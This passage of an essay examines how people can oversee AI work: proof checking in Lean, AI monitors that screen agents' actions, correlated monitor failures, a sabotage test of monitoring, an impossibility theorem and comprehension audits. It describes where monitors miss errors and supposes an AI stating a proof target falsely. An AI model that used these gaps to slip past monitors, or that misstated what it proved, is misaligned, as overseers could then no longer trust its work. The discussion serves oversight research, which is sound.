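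Those four kinds of text differ in content and length as well as legibility, so the study doesn't show that making a given trace clearer would make a model worse. It also relied on ratings, and people don't always do better with the format they prefer. Still, it gives developers a reason not to use one text for both purposes. A model could write whatever trace helps it most and then write a separate solution for people to check. That would be enough for an arithmetic problem, but not for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the real reason for the decision.

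### Having a computer check the proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes have a computer check an argument instead of reading it themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A specialist who needed a week to check each one would take almost 14 years to finish. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof against the rules of logic. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that results without such a proof could contain errors.

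A proof checker helps with both length and difficulty. It can check an argument too long for any person to read, whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote it. The reader has to trust only the checker, which is the same for every proof and which many people can examine.

But the checker can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has settled this famous question at the time the request is made. The AI writes the formal statement like this:

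*For every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2.*

The statement doesn't require p and q to be different numbers, an omission that is easy to miss. Any prime larger than n can serve as both, so the statement follows from the long-known fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but the famous question would remain open. Someone has to notice the missing condition, which takes mathematical knowledge, even though one line is much quicker to read than a long proof. In advanced fields, the statement may also depend on pages of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake.

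Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a specification, which is a stronger guarantee than passing a set of tests. But neither a proof nor a test catches a mistake in the specification. And many questions have no formal statement to prove in Lean, such as whether a patient would rather put up with a cough than change his tablets.

### AI systems that read for people

When nobody can write a formal statement, another AI system can read the work and report to a person. Anthropic already does much of its monitoring this way. Mint reports that an automated monitor examines every action by the company's agents before they carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions analysed from August. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

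The person now has to trust the AI reader as well as the AI that did the work. She can't judge the reader by the quality of its reports, because they leave out any problems it missed. She could instead plant known errors and count how many it reports, or read a random sample of the work it passed. Reasoning traces from some of the newest models also contain less of the evidence the reader needs.

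Adding a second reader helps only if the two miss different things. Two readers who each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. In the second case, their agreement also gives the person more confidence than it should. Two models from the same family may be closer to that case.

How the AI reader reports what it finds also matters. If it tells the teacher booking a coach that the reasoning contains no problems, she has to trust it. If it points to the line that assumes no adults are travelling, she can check that line against what she knows about the trip without reading the rest. When the passage is too difficult for her, she still has to rely on the AI reader's track record.

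Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test such systems by directing an AI to sabotage a research process and seeing whether the monitoring catches it. They point out that this mainly tests the automated monitors and doesn't show whether the people in charge understand the work.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Suppose developers built a checker that never made a false claim. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that even this system would have to leave some questions unanswered that people could answer easily. Their theorem says that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

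- Accuracy: the system may decline to answer, but it never gives a wrong answer.
- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Trust in this sense is all or nothing, so someone who believes an AI is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't trust it.

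The proof adapts ideas that the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s. In its simplest form, it concerns an AI system, A, that examines computer programs and decides whether each one will eventually stop. A always reaches a verdict, which can be "stops", "doesn't stop" or "don't know". Someone then writes a program, G, that runs A on G's own code and does the following:

| A's verdict on G | What G does next |
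|---|---|
| "Stops" | Runs for ever |
| Anything else | Stops immediately |

If A answered "stops", G would run for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore can't give that answer, and because it doesn't, G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this way that G stops, but A can never give that answer. The proof depends on trusting A, because an inaccurate A could wrongly answer "stops" and send G into an endless loop.

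The full proof also covers systems that don't always reach a verdict and systems that behave partly at random. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to checking whether a route exists between two points in a network. They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. If a system always finishes and states probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that stops with at least 99 per cent probability and on which the system never gives an answer.

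The same thing can happen to a person. Suppose Ann never says anything false, and a friend asks her, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong. So she can't say yes, which makes yes the right answer, as everyone who trusts her can see. Ann can't give the right answer because the question is about her own answer, not because she reasons poorly. The program G is about A's answer in the same way.

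Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and good enough in practice. They do not argue that people reason better than AI in general. Developers could train a new system to recognise G, but someone could then write another program that defeats it in the same way.

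The theorem doesn't guarantee people a role in a partnership with AI either, because a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also prove that G stops. People who want to know whether they can rely on an AI to check a contract or a bridge design will learn far more from its track record.

### What is left for the person

If machines do most of the checking, people can still choose what the work is for. A proof checker needs a statement to prove, and a coding agent needs to know which customers should get a discount. An AI can suggest goals and predict what someone will want, but the person has to live with the result, and she may discover what she wants only when she sees a draft. Making that choice requires some understanding of the work, because someone who can't follow what the AI is doing may not know there was a choice to make.

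People can also supply private knowledge, such as the fact that a patient has stopped taking his tablets. This helps even an AI that reasons better than they do, because reasoning can't replace a missing fact. But this contribution may shrink, since a pharmacy record showing that the patient hasn't collected his prescription would give the AI much the same information. Licklider expected the whole partnership to be temporary, and better records could end this part of it without any advance in machine reasoning.

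People's values stay relevant longer than their private facts, because values still matter after the AI has learned them. The patient may prefer a slightly higher risk of a stroke to a drug that makes him tired. An AI could learn this preference and apply it correctly, but he would still have the right to change his mind.

Meaningful responsibility is harder to maintain. A company can always name an employee who approves the AI's work, but if she doesn't understand it, her approval adds no check and she takes the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of preventing. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of research when it completes most of the task and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what she approves.

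One proposal is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a piece of work at an AI company, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI assistance. They must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and know the results well. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The team passes if every important part is understood by at least one member. If the team fails on a part, work on that part and any release that depends on it stop until the team can explain it.

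The audits would cover only a sample of the work, so people would not have to read everything. Knowing that an audit is possible may also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. However, audits would take up some of the time that AI was meant to save, and an articulate team might pass without having noticed a serious flaw. A trial would need to compare teams with and without audits and count the errors that reach users.

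An audit can also reveal that the AI's work has become too hard for the team to understand. If the team has had enough time and still can't explain the work, the company has to simplify it, find someone who can explain it, or stop using it. Otherwise, the company has to drop the requirement that anyone understand the work and rely on machine checks and a track record. An employee who then signs the approval is no longer checking the AI's work, so the company should not count her signature as a safeguard.
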